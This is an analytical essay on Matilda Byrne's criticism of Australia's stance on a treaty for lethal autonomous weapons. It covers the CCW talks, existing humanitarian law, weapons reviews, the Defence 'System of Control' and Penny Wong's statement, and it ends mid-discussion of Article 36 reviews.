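# Matilda Byrne's criticism of Australia's diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons

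## Who Matilda Byrne is and where autonomous weapons are negotiated

Matilda Byrne is an Australian disarmament campaigner and academic. She coordinates the Australian branch of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets using sensor data, without a person choosing each one. The United Nations calls them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them "killer robots". Since 2020 Byrne has criticised Australian governments of both major parties, under Scott Morrison and from May 2022 under Anthony Albanese, for resisting such a treaty. Both governments have held that existing law covers these weapons.

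### Byrne and her texts

Byrne came to the subject through SafeGround, a small Australian non-profit that works to reduce the harm from old and new weapons. She joined its committee in 2015, while she was a student, and served as its secretary. SafeGround took over the Australian side of the campaign at the start of 2019 and appointed her coordinator. The work has included a panel in Sydney with the AI researcher Toby Walsh in April 2019, roundtables in Melbourne, and an action at Parliament House in Canberra in February 2020. The wider coalition dates from 2012 and has more than 240 member organisations in 70 countries, according to SafeGround's unsigned primer *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

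Her academic post is at RMIT University in Melbourne, where she has taught global governance, including disarmament and autonomous weapons, as a sessional lecturer (hired by the teaching period), according to her Australian Institute of International Affairs biography (Byrne, 2023). Her doctoral research was on a different subject, the responsibility to protect and the response to atrocity crimes, according to SafeGround's *Unpacking Australia's Arms Industry* (2025), a podcast on which she was a guest. Her postgraduate training is therefore in international relations rather than law or engineering, which matters a little when an argument depends on what a legal rule requires or what software can do.

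Four of her texts carry most of the criticism:

- An interview of 24 September 2020. Rodsted (2020), in *Matilda Byrne on Australia and Killer Robots*, questioned her for *Stay in Command*, SafeGround's own podcast series, in a year when the pandemic had disrupted the international talks. John Rodsted spoke for the same organisation as his guest, so she met little resistance.
- An article of 17 June 2021 on SafeGround's website. The expert group in Geneva had just postponed its June session, put an informal online exchange in its place and invited states to send written proposals. Byrne (2021), in *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, wrote before Australia's proposal came out, so what she said about it was a forecast.
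- An article of 5 July 2023 in *Australian Outlook*, the commentary site of a foreign-policy institute. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* followed a run of regional conferences, among them one in Costa Rica where 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries committed themselves to a treaty. It is the mildest of the four, and in it Byrne granted that Australia had become more constructive.
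- An article of 3 February 2026 for the investigative outlet Declassified Australia, under the headline *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*. Consortium News reprinted it a day later as Byrne's *Red Lines & AI Warfare* (2026). The expert group was entering the last year of its mandate, and Foreign Minister Penny Wong had told the UN Security Council the previous September that machines must never decide over life and death. Byrne held the government's policy up against that sentence.

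Byrne has also written for Declassified Australia. *Killing by Algorithm* (2023) is mostly about Australian arms companies, and *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024) followed an intergovernmental conference in Vienna. In *Autonomous Weapons Must Be Controlled Urgently* (2024), a policy brief for the University of Melbourne, she urged Australia to argue for a treaty at that year's UN Summit of the Future.

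Some texts associated with Byrne are by other people. The longest is the report *Australia Out of the Loop* (Caldwell, 2020). Its cover names both women, but Caldwell wrote it and Byrne edited it, and the international campaign helped to pay for it. Caldwell and Byrne clearly shared material: Caldwell's example of a child who picks up a gun in a war zone, and whom a machine would take for a combatant, also appears in Byrne's interview a month later. McNabb (2021) wrote *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* jointly with SafeGround, which published it that December, on the eve of a major conference in Geneva. Its language is harsher than Byrne's usually is, and she should not be held responsible for it.

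### What makes a weapon autonomous

The same loitering munition can fall on either side of the line. Loitering munitions are small drones with warheads that circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into the target. Boeing's subsidiary Insitu Pacific and the Australian company Innovaero have developed one called the Owl, which can fly 200 kilometres and stay over an area for 30 minutes. Byrne reported for Declassified Australia that an Australian special operations unit was testing the Owl in 2024.

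If such a drone sends video back to an operator, who sees a truck, judges it to be military and orders the dive, the drone is a remote-controlled weapon. If the operator instead only marks out a search area and launches the drone, software on board compares what the camera picks up with stored target profiles, and the drone attacks when the match is close enough. No person has chosen that truck or the moment of attack, though the airframe, camera and explosive may be the same. A drone that proposes a target and attacks unless a person stops it within some seconds falls between these two cases, and people disagree about whether the human role in it is significant.

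Byrne listed the Owl among weapons with growing autonomy but did not claim that it picks its own targets. Her closest example of a weapon that could is the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone whose maker says it can identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself. She wrote in 2024 that using it in that mode would be the start of autonomous weapons attacking on the battlefield.

Her own definition has shifted. In the 2020 interview, she defined killer robots as weapons that use artificial intelligence and have "no human that oversees or intervenes or controls the targeting of people". By June 2024, she defined them as weapons that detect a target and apply force on the basis of sensor data, such as a heat imprint or an acoustic signature, rather than direct human input. The second definition is much wider. It covers attacks on objects as well as people and does not require AI,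 so a naval mine that goes off at the sound of a ship's engine would seem to meet it. A definition this wide makes sense only if the treaty bans some of the weapons that meet it and regulates the rest, which is what the campaign came to ask for.

States have also had difficulty defining autonomous weapons, and they have more at stake. The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, observed that no internationally agreed definition exists and that most current systems still involve some human intervention, even if only to switch them on. Almost no weapon is autonomous if switching it on counts as human control, but if a person has to choose each target, armed forces have owned autonomous weapons for decades. The definition would determine which weapons a treaty covers, so a government with weapons in development has reason to care about it.

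The lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons can also be convenient for governments. When a question in the Australian parliament in April 2023 raised the export of such technology, the reply on behalf of Defence Minister Richard Marles was that "there is no widely agreed definition of autonomous weapons". Byrne complained in her Declassified Australia article that August that this avoided confirming whether any exports had taken place. The statement was correct, but it was a poor answer, because a government can describe what its companies sell without an internationally agreed term.

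That reply is now dated, because on 4 September 2026 the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus a report containing a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting about the adoption, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The characterization is a common description for the purposes of the talks, and no treaty yet gives it legal force.

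### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, set out mainly in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Much of it also binds every state as customary law. It governs how parties fight, whatever the reasons for the war. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the Australian military's manual, which Caldwell quotes, a commander has to "weigh" one against the other. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they expected.

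These rules do not mention autonomous weapons, but they apply to any weapon, and states check new weapons against them through Article 36 reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result, and no outside body oversees the review. Australia is a party to the protocol and relies heavily on these reviews in its case against new law.

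### Geneva and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon, and a state can join some protocols without joining others. In 1995 the parties added a protocol against lasers designed to blind, before any army had used them in war. Byrne cites this protocol as the model for autonomous weapons. She overstated the case in SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots* (2025), the full transcript of the 2020 interview, when she said that such lasers "were never made". A Chinese company had offered one for sale in 1995. The precedent still supports her argument, because the ban came before any casualties.

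CCW parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a decision passes only if no party objects. A single state can therefore stop the others from adopting a protocol, even one it would be free not to join. Because the parties don't vote, there is also no record of which states would have voted against a proposal. Byrne has usually named Russia as the state that blocks progress, and in August 2023 she listed the United States, Israel and India with it as opponents of regulation. While Russia objects, a government with quieter doubts doesn't need to block a proposal itself, and outsiders have to infer its position from its speeches and working papers.

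Discussion of autonomous weapons began there in 2014, with three years of informal meetings. The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017. Byrne's 2023 article dates the group slightly too early, to 2014. The GGE is a meeting of government delegations, with diplomats, military lawyers and some technical specialists, so the word "experts" is misleading. Any party may take part. The Red Cross and campaign groups attend and speak but have no say in decisions.

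In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, the first of which affirms that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. They also asked the group to recommend a "normative and operational framework" in time for the treaty's review conference at the end of 2021. The phrase could cover anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. The group then lost much of its meeting time to the pandemic. By December 2021, McNabb wrote, a majority of countries were calling for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The group could not agree on a recommendation, and the conference extended the talks. It is hard to know how much the lost sessions mattered. The group met again in 2022 and 2023 without the same disruption and still did not reach negotiations.

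In November 2023 the parties agreed a more specific mandate. They asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", together with other possible measures. "Elements" means the building blocks of a text, such as a description of the weapons, rules on human control and provisions on responsibility. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" made agreement possible, because states that wanted a treaty could treat the work as a first draft of one, while states that did not could take part knowing that the same paragraphs might end up in a non-binding political declaration. The group met formally for ten days each year from 2024 to 2026. Drafting paragraphs was an advance on exchanging views, but it did not settle the question that divides Byrne from her government. In September 2026 the group referred the choice of a next step to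 the review conference scheduled for that November.

### What the General Assembly can do

All 193 UN member states belong to the General Assembly in New York, whereas Byrne counted 64 states outside the CCW in 2024, among them Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and most of the Pacific island countries. Each Assembly member has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. In late 2023 the committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour, five against and eight abstentions, whereas any one of the five opposing states could have blocked it in Geneva.

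However, such a resolution does not bind anyone, so a government can vote for it and change nothing at home. The Assembly can make recommendations, ask for reports and call meetings, and the 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. But the Assembly can also open negotiations on a treaty, or adopt one that has failed elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within days its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, and the treaty now binds the states that have ratified it. An Australian diplomat, Peter Woolcott, had presided over the conference, and in the 2020 interview Byrne cited Australia's work on the treaty as the kind of leadership she wanted to see again.

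## Australia's reluctance to support a treaty and Byrne's case for one

### From "premature" to unconvinced

In March 2018 Foreign Minister Julie Bishop called it "premature" to consider banning fully autonomous weapons, according to SBS's *Killer robots a 'grave threat to humanity'*. She gave the same answer to 122 AI and robotics academics who had asked the prime minister to back a ban. UNSW's *Open Letter to PM of Australia* summarises her reply, which also promised that there would always be "human interaction" with such weapons, a weak promise because launching a weapon is also an interaction.

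That November an Australian delegate explained the position to the CCW parties, in a statement published as the Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018). The delegate said that states had no agreed definition of the weapons and no broad understanding of the technology, and that they disagreed about whether such weapons existed or ever would. But the delegate also had "no doubt" that autonomous technology brought benefits, including fewer civilian casualties, and wanted the GGE to spend more time on them. If states understood the technology too poorly to regulate it, the delegate had little basis for being certain that it reduced civilian casualties, and the statement gave no example or figure.

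The government has since made the humanitarian claim more cautiously. In August 2021 Josh Wilson, then an opposition Labor MP, put questions to Defence, and McNabb quoted the answers that December. The department said autonomous weapons "could have the potential to save lives" by reducing collateral damage and the risk to its own personnel. That may well be true of some of them, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles protects the people below. But keeping a crew at home does not in itself protect people living near the target. Byrne overstated the opposite case in 2020 when she said "we know" that these weapons will fail to identify military targets correctly, because nobody could know that about weapons still in development.

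Defence's answer to Wilson went further than Bishop's rejection of a ban. Defence said it was premature "to ban or to otherwise agree on a new legal framework" because of "a lack of consensus and understanding of the technology". Lack of consensus is an odd reason for the government to give, since it was itself withholding agreement.

Labor kept the policy after it won office. In 2023 Australia told the General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate, according to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that belongs to the campaign. That July, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Byrne quoted the government as saying it "remains to be convinced new international law is required". The objection about timing can become outdated. The GGE's characterization of September 2026, for instance, provides some of the common understanding that Australia found missing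 in 2018. The objection that a treaty isn't needed depends on whether existing law is enough.

More recent official wording is vaguer. In a working paper of 26 November 2025, the Australian Government (2025) promised to "do its utmost to contribute to a successful GGE outcome" but did not say what legal form that outcome would take. Australia's underlying position seems unchanged. *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* (Powell, 2026), published in The Australian, lists Australia with Russia and the United States among the states that oppose a new binding instrument and consider existing law sufficient.

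### Byrne's argument for early rules

In a 2020 interview published by SafeGround, Byrne took "premature" to mean that Australia "would like to have the option to potentially develop" these weapons. Australia does keep that option by not accepting a prohibition, but her claim about its intent needs evidence. As evidence, she cited a remark by General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, that there is never one answer to where a human would be involved. She thought this allowed for no human control at all.

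Campbell's remark has a more innocent reading. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, reports that even states that want human control say its exact nature depends on the weapon and the setting. SBS also reported in 2020 that the defence force had a policy against letting machines alone decide to kill. But such a policy is a weak safeguard if officials will not confirm it, and Byrne's better evidence came in 2023, when she wrote that the government had not confirmed, even when asked explicitly, that it would ensure human control.

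Australia's 2018 statement contains a stronger argument for Byrne's position than the one she made. The delegate told the CCW parties that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". If so, Australia would lose nothing by banning them. A government that believes this and still refuses a ban must fear that it would cover other weapons the government wants, or that rivals would cheat. Both fears are reasonable, but they concern how a treaty is drafted and whether other states can be trusted, and waiting does not settle either question.

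Byrne argues that a country developing autonomy should want to know where the limits are. In June 2021 she wrote that innovation needs "limits and delineation of what is and is not acceptable". Her most concrete example was engineers who hesitate to build machines that find and kill agricultural pests because, without regulation, somebody could turn the same system into a weapon. By 2026 she had extended the argument to AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She argued that partners who build systems together would benefit from shared requirements instead of differing interpretations of humanitarian law.

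Evidence to a parliamentary inquiry gives this some support. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records that the research organisation RAND Australia told the inquiry that the Australian Army's definitions of levels of autonomy resemble those of the United States, Britain and China, but that each "differs to some legally significant degree". Still, Australia, the United States and Britain could agree on common limits among themselves, and Australia could set its own by policy at any time. Only a treaty could also bind other states, though Russia would probably not join.

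In 2021 Byrne quoted a speech by the Labor MP Andrew Leigh that offers an answer. Leigh argued that states should write the rules on the assumption that the worst governments will use the weapons, as they did with poison gas. The ban on gas has not stopped every user, but it has made use rare and disgraceful. It is much less clear whether disgrace would deter a state that expected to win battles with autonomous weapons.

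### Blinding lasers as a precedent

A weapon is easier to ban before armies have bought it and come to depend on it, and Byrne's example is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. In the 2020 interview she also cited the protocol as evidence that a ban need not hold back the wider technology, since laser research continued. Caldwell had given the same assurance about peaceful uses of autonomy a month earlier.

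The comparison is better than it looks in one respect, because lasers were also a general capability in 1995. Armies already used them to measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol left those uses alone and prohibited only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Negotiators could likewise prohibit particular uses of autonomy.

Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers more than they resemble them, however. Blindness is a single effect that a lawyer can describe in a line, whereas autonomy is a way of operating almost any weapon. Whether a drone is autonomous can depend on its software alone, so an inspector would have trouble telling. Byrne said in the same interview that once someone has developed such a system for one purpose, "it's easy to then change how it's used". That is a good reason to worry, but it also weakens the reassurance she drew from lasers. If civilian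 and military autonomy are so nearly interchangeable, a ban that leaves civilian work untouched also leaves people the means to break it. She cited Toby Walsh's estimate that a crude autonomous weapon would take about four weeks to build from existing technology.

Armies also gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers. Byrne herself lists among the attractions of autonomous weapons that they react faster than any human and never tire, and governments will not give up those advantages as easily.

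It is unclear whether a treaty could still be preventive. Several states told the UN that automatic air and missile defences had been in service for decades without legal controversy, and they did not want a treaty to cover them. Human Rights Watch accepts that some autonomous weapons, narrowly limited in where and how long they operate, have existed for years. In 2021 The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, mentioned a report that a Turkish drone had seemingly decided by itself to attack a person. In Declassified Australia in June 2024, Byrne still thought such attacks were yet to come, and she relayed a warning from that year's Vienna conference that time was running out for preventive rules.

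A treaty might still prevent the routine use of machines that seek out and kill people. Landmines are the closer precedent for banning weapons already in service. Anti-personnel mines also kill without anyone choosing the victim, and more than 120 states signed a ban on them in 1997, even though armies had already laid enormous numbers of them. But that ban came after decades of casualties, which Byrne wants to avoid with autonomous weapons.

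### The treaty the campaign wants

"Ban" is no longer a good name for what the campaign is asking for. Byrne herself was calling in 2021 for a treaty that combined prohibitions with positive obligations, meaning things a state must do. SafeGround's 2025 primer, drawing on the international campaign's guide for policymakers, divides the treaty into three elements:

- A general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.
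- Prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those that nobody can meaningfully control. The second group includes weapons whose area and duration of operation users cannot limit, and weapons whose triggers users cannot predict or understand.
- Positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons, covering how people make decisions with them, how the technology works and how forces operate it.

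The treaty would prohibit a loitering munition that circles and then attacks by itself if its software searches for people, however short the flight. A munition that searches for radars could remain legal, provided that its users confined it to a known area and understood what would set it off. A missile-defence battery would probably be allowed as well, which answers much of the worry about systems already in service. The line between people and objects is not always clear. A weapon that recognises military trucks also kills the drivers, yet it would apparently come under the lighter rules, because the prohibition is aimed at machines that detect and classify people.

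Much depends on the word "meaningful", and The Strategist complained in 2021 that its practical sense was unclear. States have since suggested elements of it to the UN, including the ability to limit a weapon's targets, area and time in operation, and to interrupt it. The ethicist Deane-Peter Baker of the University of New South Wales told Powell that a "human in the loop" requires a reliable communications link, and that with such a link "you might just as well use a remotely piloted system". This is a strong objection to a rule that a person must approve every strike. The campaign's treaty doesn't appear to impose that rule on weapons aimed at objects, which can be controlled partly through limits set before launch. For weapons aimed at people, the campaign would accept Baker's conclusion and leave the choice of target to a person.

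Outside the proposed bans, Australia and Stop Killer Robots may differ less over what armed forces should do than over whether a treaty should oblige them to do it. By Byrne's account in 2023, Australia endorsed measures on the design, development and use of autonomous weapons but insisted that they must not reflect a legal requirement. In a statement to the GGE in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked for the words "in addition to their legal obligations" to be deleted from one part of the rolling text, because it wanted the measures listed there to become the basis for law.

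### Byrne's changing assessment

In 2020 Byrne called Australia's position "incredibly disappointing", mainly because she saw no attempt to engage with the idea of human control. She was even harsher about a $9 million Defence-funded research project on making autonomous weapons behave ethically. She thought the government should have ruled the weapons out instead. The following June she did not expect Australia's next submission to be any better.

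By July 2023 Byrne thought that Australia had "acted more constructively than previously" in that year's expert meetings. A month later, in Declassified Australia, she wrote that the change began with Labor's election and that Australian delegates now engaged with other countries' ideas. She did not claim that the policy had changed. Leigh and another Labor MP, Maria Vamvakinou, had pressed the Morrison government on the issue in 2021, and Byrne was now quoting their speeches to the Labor government.

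Byrne then became more critical. In June 2024 she found no sign that the Albanese government was taking the issue seriously enough, and that December *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots* (Byrne, 2024) placed Australia in "a small handful of states resisting new law". In February 2026 she wrote that Australia's claim to support progress "appears empty". Her 2023 praise was for how Australian diplomats behaved in meetings, so it is compatible with her later criticism of what they would agree to. Her 2026 phrase "unregulated AI warfare" is an exaggeration even by her own account, because the same article discusses humanitarian law and the System of Control. Her actual complaint is that Australia's framework has no specific requirements for human control.

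### Alliance, AUKUS and industry

Byrne explains Australia's reluctance mainly by its ties to the United States. In 2020 she thought it "quite naive" to see no link, though she conceded that Australia does not say so openly. In support, she cited Greens senator Jordon Steele-John's opinion that Australia likes to feel needed. The similarity between the allies' positions is better evidence. The United States also called a pre-emptive ban "premature", The Strategist noted in 2021, and Britain thought one might be "counterproductive". That November the British defence minister Annabel Goldie said that "the UK and our partners are unconvinced" by calls for a binding instrument, Computer Weekly reported. Australia used very similar wording in 2023. This doesn't establish that Australia gave up a view of its own, since allies who meet constantly pick up each other's phrases.

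AUKUS has a documented role in the weapons programmes. Its second pillar covers AI and autonomy, and a 2024 exercise in Australia under that pillar tested the uncrewed submarine Ghost Shark and a version of the Owl. But the three governments announced AUKUS in September 2021, more than three years after Bishop used the word "premature", so the pact can't have created Australia's position on a treaty, though it may have made that position harder to abandon.

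Australia's spending on autonomous military systems is also documented. In 2020 Byrne put the Air Force's project with Boeing for an autonomous combat aircraft, now called Ghost Bat, at $40 million. Powell reports more than $2 billion for Ghost Bat and $1.7 billion for Ghost Shark, which the American company Anduril makes. Both can carry out strikes, and in a trial in late 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile. Australia clearly has an investment to protect. But an aircraft that flies itself does not necessarily choose its own targets. After Ghost Bat's first flight in 2021, a writer for The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, described only its potential to become the military's "first fully autonomous lethal weapon system". Byrne's articles list many contracts and partnerships, but they cite no official or document to show that a contract shaped Australian diplomacy.

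Australia also has its own reasons to be reluctant. The government's 2023 defence review sought "asymmetric advantage", meaning the use of advanced technology to offset an adversary's strengths. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the parliamentary inquiry that automation would make better use of the military's limited supply of trained people. The 2026 National Defence Strategy describes AI as a force multiplier, according to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026). A country with a small military and a very long coastline could arrive at the same policy without American encouragement. Byrne points out that Australia signed the landmine treaty in 1997 when the United States did not. This shows, as she intends, that Australia can choose for itself, but it also weakens the alliance as an explanation for Australia's reluctance.

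Many states outside AUKUS have also been cautious. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records that in May 2025 Australia spoke for 21 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and Sweden, in warning against a process outside the Geneva group. Nineteen of the 21 are not in AUKUS, but all are American allies, so the list fits Byrne's broader explanation better than her narrower one. Joining the statement does not amount to opposing a treaty. Portugal joined it, although Byrne says Portugal also belonged to an Ibero-American group that had committed itself to a binding instrument in 2023. Russia and India, both on her list of opponents, are not American allies, but like Australia, the United States and Israel, they have military industries already working on autonomy.

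## Whether existing humanitarian law and weapons reviews are enough

### Australia's case for the law it has

Australia's best argument against a treaty is that the law already bars its forces from using an uncontrollable weapon. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. According to the Parliament of Australia, Defence told the parliamentary inquiry that it reviews new and materially modified weapons before acquiring or using them, and that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully.

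General rules also cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons has to define them, and autonomy, as Conn (2025) observes, cuts across the usual classes of munition, delivery system and purpose. A lawyer reviewing a particular missile and its test results doesn't need a definition of the whole category, which is a real advantage given how long the GGE took to agree on even a characterization.

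The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024), a submission to the same inquiry, summarises Australia's weapons review procedure, using a paper that Australia gave the GGE in 2018. A directive from the Chief of the Defence Force makes reviews compulsory. Weapons lawyers in Defence first decide whether the item is a weapon. They then record its normal use and technical details, and assess it against principles that the International Court of Justice stated in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The main principles forbid weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering.

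A weapon such as a rifle can pass a legal review even though some uses of it would be illegal, because the reviewer presumes that the soldier will obey the law. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain why this presumption fails when the weapon takes over part of the soldier's legal task. The reviewer then has to decide how well the weapon must distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, and how much human input the targeting needs. Sanders and Copeland also say that lawyers have to be involved while engineers are still designing and training the system, and that a weapon that keeps learning needs repeated review.

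### The System of Control

Australia presented its System of Control to the GGE in a working paper of March 2019. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, describes the system's nine stages, which run from government strategy to after-action evaluation. Sanders, a former army legal officer at the University of Queensland, gives the example of a rifle. The government decides to buy it, testers check that it performs as expected, lawyers review it, soldiers learn its limits, and orders restrict when they may fire, so the soldier's decision to shoot is only the last of many controls.

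An autonomous weapon would rely more on the earlier controls. For instance, engineers could program it not to strike in conditions where nobody could properly assess proportionality. Sanders concludes that, with suitable design and limits on deployment, a weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes "without human intervention past the decision to deploy the system".

The Australian Department of Defence's newer *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) also require staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they study, develop or buy a weapon that contains AI. One named official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for the system at each stage of its life, and Defence must document every handover to the next officer. The Accountable Officer must also record and accept the system's risks and limitations.

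### Whether a machine can follow the rules

In a 2020 interview that SafeGround transcribed, Byrne replied that no machine could comply with the law's central rules. Her example was a child who picks up a gun "for two seconds" to see what it is. Software that looks for armed people would recognise the gun correctly but would wrongly treat anyone holding one as a combatant, an error that a better camera would not correct.

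She was less convincing about protective symbols. By her account, the Defence-funded ethics project proposed teaching machines not to fire at a red cross, and she objected that a terrorist group could paint one on its van and be immune from attack. But soldiers face the same trick, which the law already forbids, and a machine that holds its fire at a false emblem does less harm than one that fires at a real emblem.

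Byrne also called it "practically impossible" for a machine to judge proportionality, because the judgement depends on knowledge of the whole conflict. The Australian Human Rights Commission went further, saying that compliance was arguably impossible however the technology developed, since AI cannot understand the value of a human life. Neither claim settles the matter, because the law places the duty on the people who plan and order an attack. The missile does not have to judge proportionality if a commander has already done so and that judgement still holds when the missile strikes.

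Whether the judgement made at launch still holds depends largely on time and place. Sanders accepts that the military value of a strike changes with the situation around it. A commander can reasonably foresee what a munition will meet in five minutes over an isolated airfield. Over six hours above a town, a market may open or refugees may arrive, and the original judgement no longer describes the attack. The remedy is to limit the area and duration of attacks, in the way states have suggested to the UN. A GGE working paper (United Nations, 2023) adds that the limits must be strict enough for users to be able to judge the outcome of the attack. Byrne's objection is therefore a good argument for strict limits but a weak one for the claim that every autonomous weapon breaks the law.

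### Who answers for a mistake

Byrne told SafeGround that commanders are responsible for violations they could foresee and did nothing to stop. She argued that the person who deploys an AI weapon can never know how it picks targets, so no one is guilty of an error because no one could have foreseen it.

This overstates how hard the weapons are to understand. A missile that homes in on a radar signal may follow a simple rule, and a commander can know from testing how often even an opaque system fails. Someone who launched a weapon over a crowd, knowing that it often mistook civilians for soldiers, could hardly plead ignorance. The law also generally does not punish soldiers for their own honest mistakes. The remaining gap is narrower than Byrne suggests. It covers attacks that would have been crimes if a person had chosen the target, but in which the person who launched the weapon knew too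 little to be guilty.

Rain Liivoja, who led research on law and future war at the University of Queensland, accepted this difficulty in his evidence to the inquiry in March 2024. He told the subcommittee that criminal liability often depends on someone having acted with intent and knowledge, and that with an autonomous system there may be no such person. But he said the state that decided to use the system remains responsible.

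That is correct, but state responsibility, unlike criminal law, does not put any individual on trial. It allows one government to demand compensation from another, though victims may depend on their own government to pursue the claim. Investigators can at least identify Defence's Accountable Officer, but the policy does not say what happens to that officer if the weapon kills the wrong people. An official who managed a weapon's procurement years earlier may also know as little about the fatal attack as the commander does. Sanders warns that when so many people share control, each may assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance.

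A treaty would not automatically make anyone a criminal, but a duty to understand what triggers a weapon before using it would make ignorance a much weaker excuse.

### A control system without a minimum

In early 2021, Byrne (2021) wrote that Australia had described a complex System of Control to the GGE "whilst avoiding the crux of the issue". Two years later, in Declassified Australia, she said the framework had no considerations specific to autonomy. That was a little unfair, since Reaching Critical Will, which monitors UN disarmament meetings, lists the 2019 paper on the framework under the title *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In February 2026 she objected, more accurately, that the framework does not address requirements for human control in the design and use of weapons.

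Sanders views the system much more favourably than Byrne does, but largely supports Byrne's criticism. In 2024 she called it "nothing novel", a new description of how armed forces already buy weapons and authorise force, and said that Australia had yet to specify the legal standards. Somebody still has to decide, for example, how reliably a weapon must recognise its target and when it must abort because other objects have come within range of the blast, since the system's list of stages doesn't settle either question.

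The AI policy, apparently published a month after Byrne's 2026 article, supplies some of the missing detail, but not the part that concerns her. It calls human judgement "central" to lawful use. But the Accountable Officer chooses the "control model", or how people and the system interact, and the examples range from direct human oversight to machines teamed with other machines. The policy does not require a person to choose each target or prohibit a machine from choosing a human target. An officer would not breach it merely by picking a model in which nobody approved individual strikes.

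Byrne makes a similar complaint about Defence's work on ethics. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a February 2021 report, came out of a 2019 workshop, and its tools included a checklist and a risk matrix. Byrne objected that the report did not acknowledge that removing human control over targeting is "fundamentally unethical". It said instead that the point at which people exercise control "will vary". In 2023 she added, for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the report's frameworks were not government policy. The newer AI policy does not answer her first complaint, but it partly answers the second by obliging Defence to follow five principles, among them that its AI be explainable and reliable.

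Byrne's argument was weaker when, in 2020, she described Defence's ethics workshops as closed groups without independent voices. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) counted more than 100 participants at the 2019 workshop, including academics, international organisations and journalists. Attendance does not prove influence, but the workshop was not closed in the way she implied.

### Penny Wong's "never"

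Wong told the Security Council in September 2025 that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Byrne argued that if Wong meant this, Australia should support rules that require human control.

Byrne quoted the words correctly but left out what came before them. In the Australian Foreign Minister's *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), Wong had just been speaking about nuclear war, which human judgement and conscience had so far restrained. But Wong had also named "unmanned systems" alongside nuclear weapons as a danger, so Byrne could fairly apply the sentence to them. The statement is harder to read as a promise of a treaty, because Wong went on to say that "together, we must set the rules and establish the norms", which a non-binding declaration could satisfy. According to the United Nations transcript, the Secretary-General, António Guterres,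 used the same debate to repeat his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without human control and for a binding instrument by 2026, but Wong did not endorse it.

The conflict with Defence's own approach is more serious. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission, a 2020 concept paper by the Australian Defence Force claimed that autonomous systems might one day comply with humanitarian law and would then be preferable to human operators. On that view, delegation is acceptable once the machine performs well enough, but Wong's "never" rules it out however well the machine performs. The government can reconcile the two only by saying that the officer who launches the weapon has made the decision of life and death, even if software later selects who is killed. That is a possible reading of "delegated", but few people who heard Wong would have understood it that way.

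### What reviews cannot guarantee

Byrne's main texts do not mention Article 36, an odd omission when weapons reviews are so central to the government's case. The closest reference is a passage in the 2020 report she edited, where Caldwell complained that Australian delegates deflected attention from human control by repeatedly pointing to the review process.

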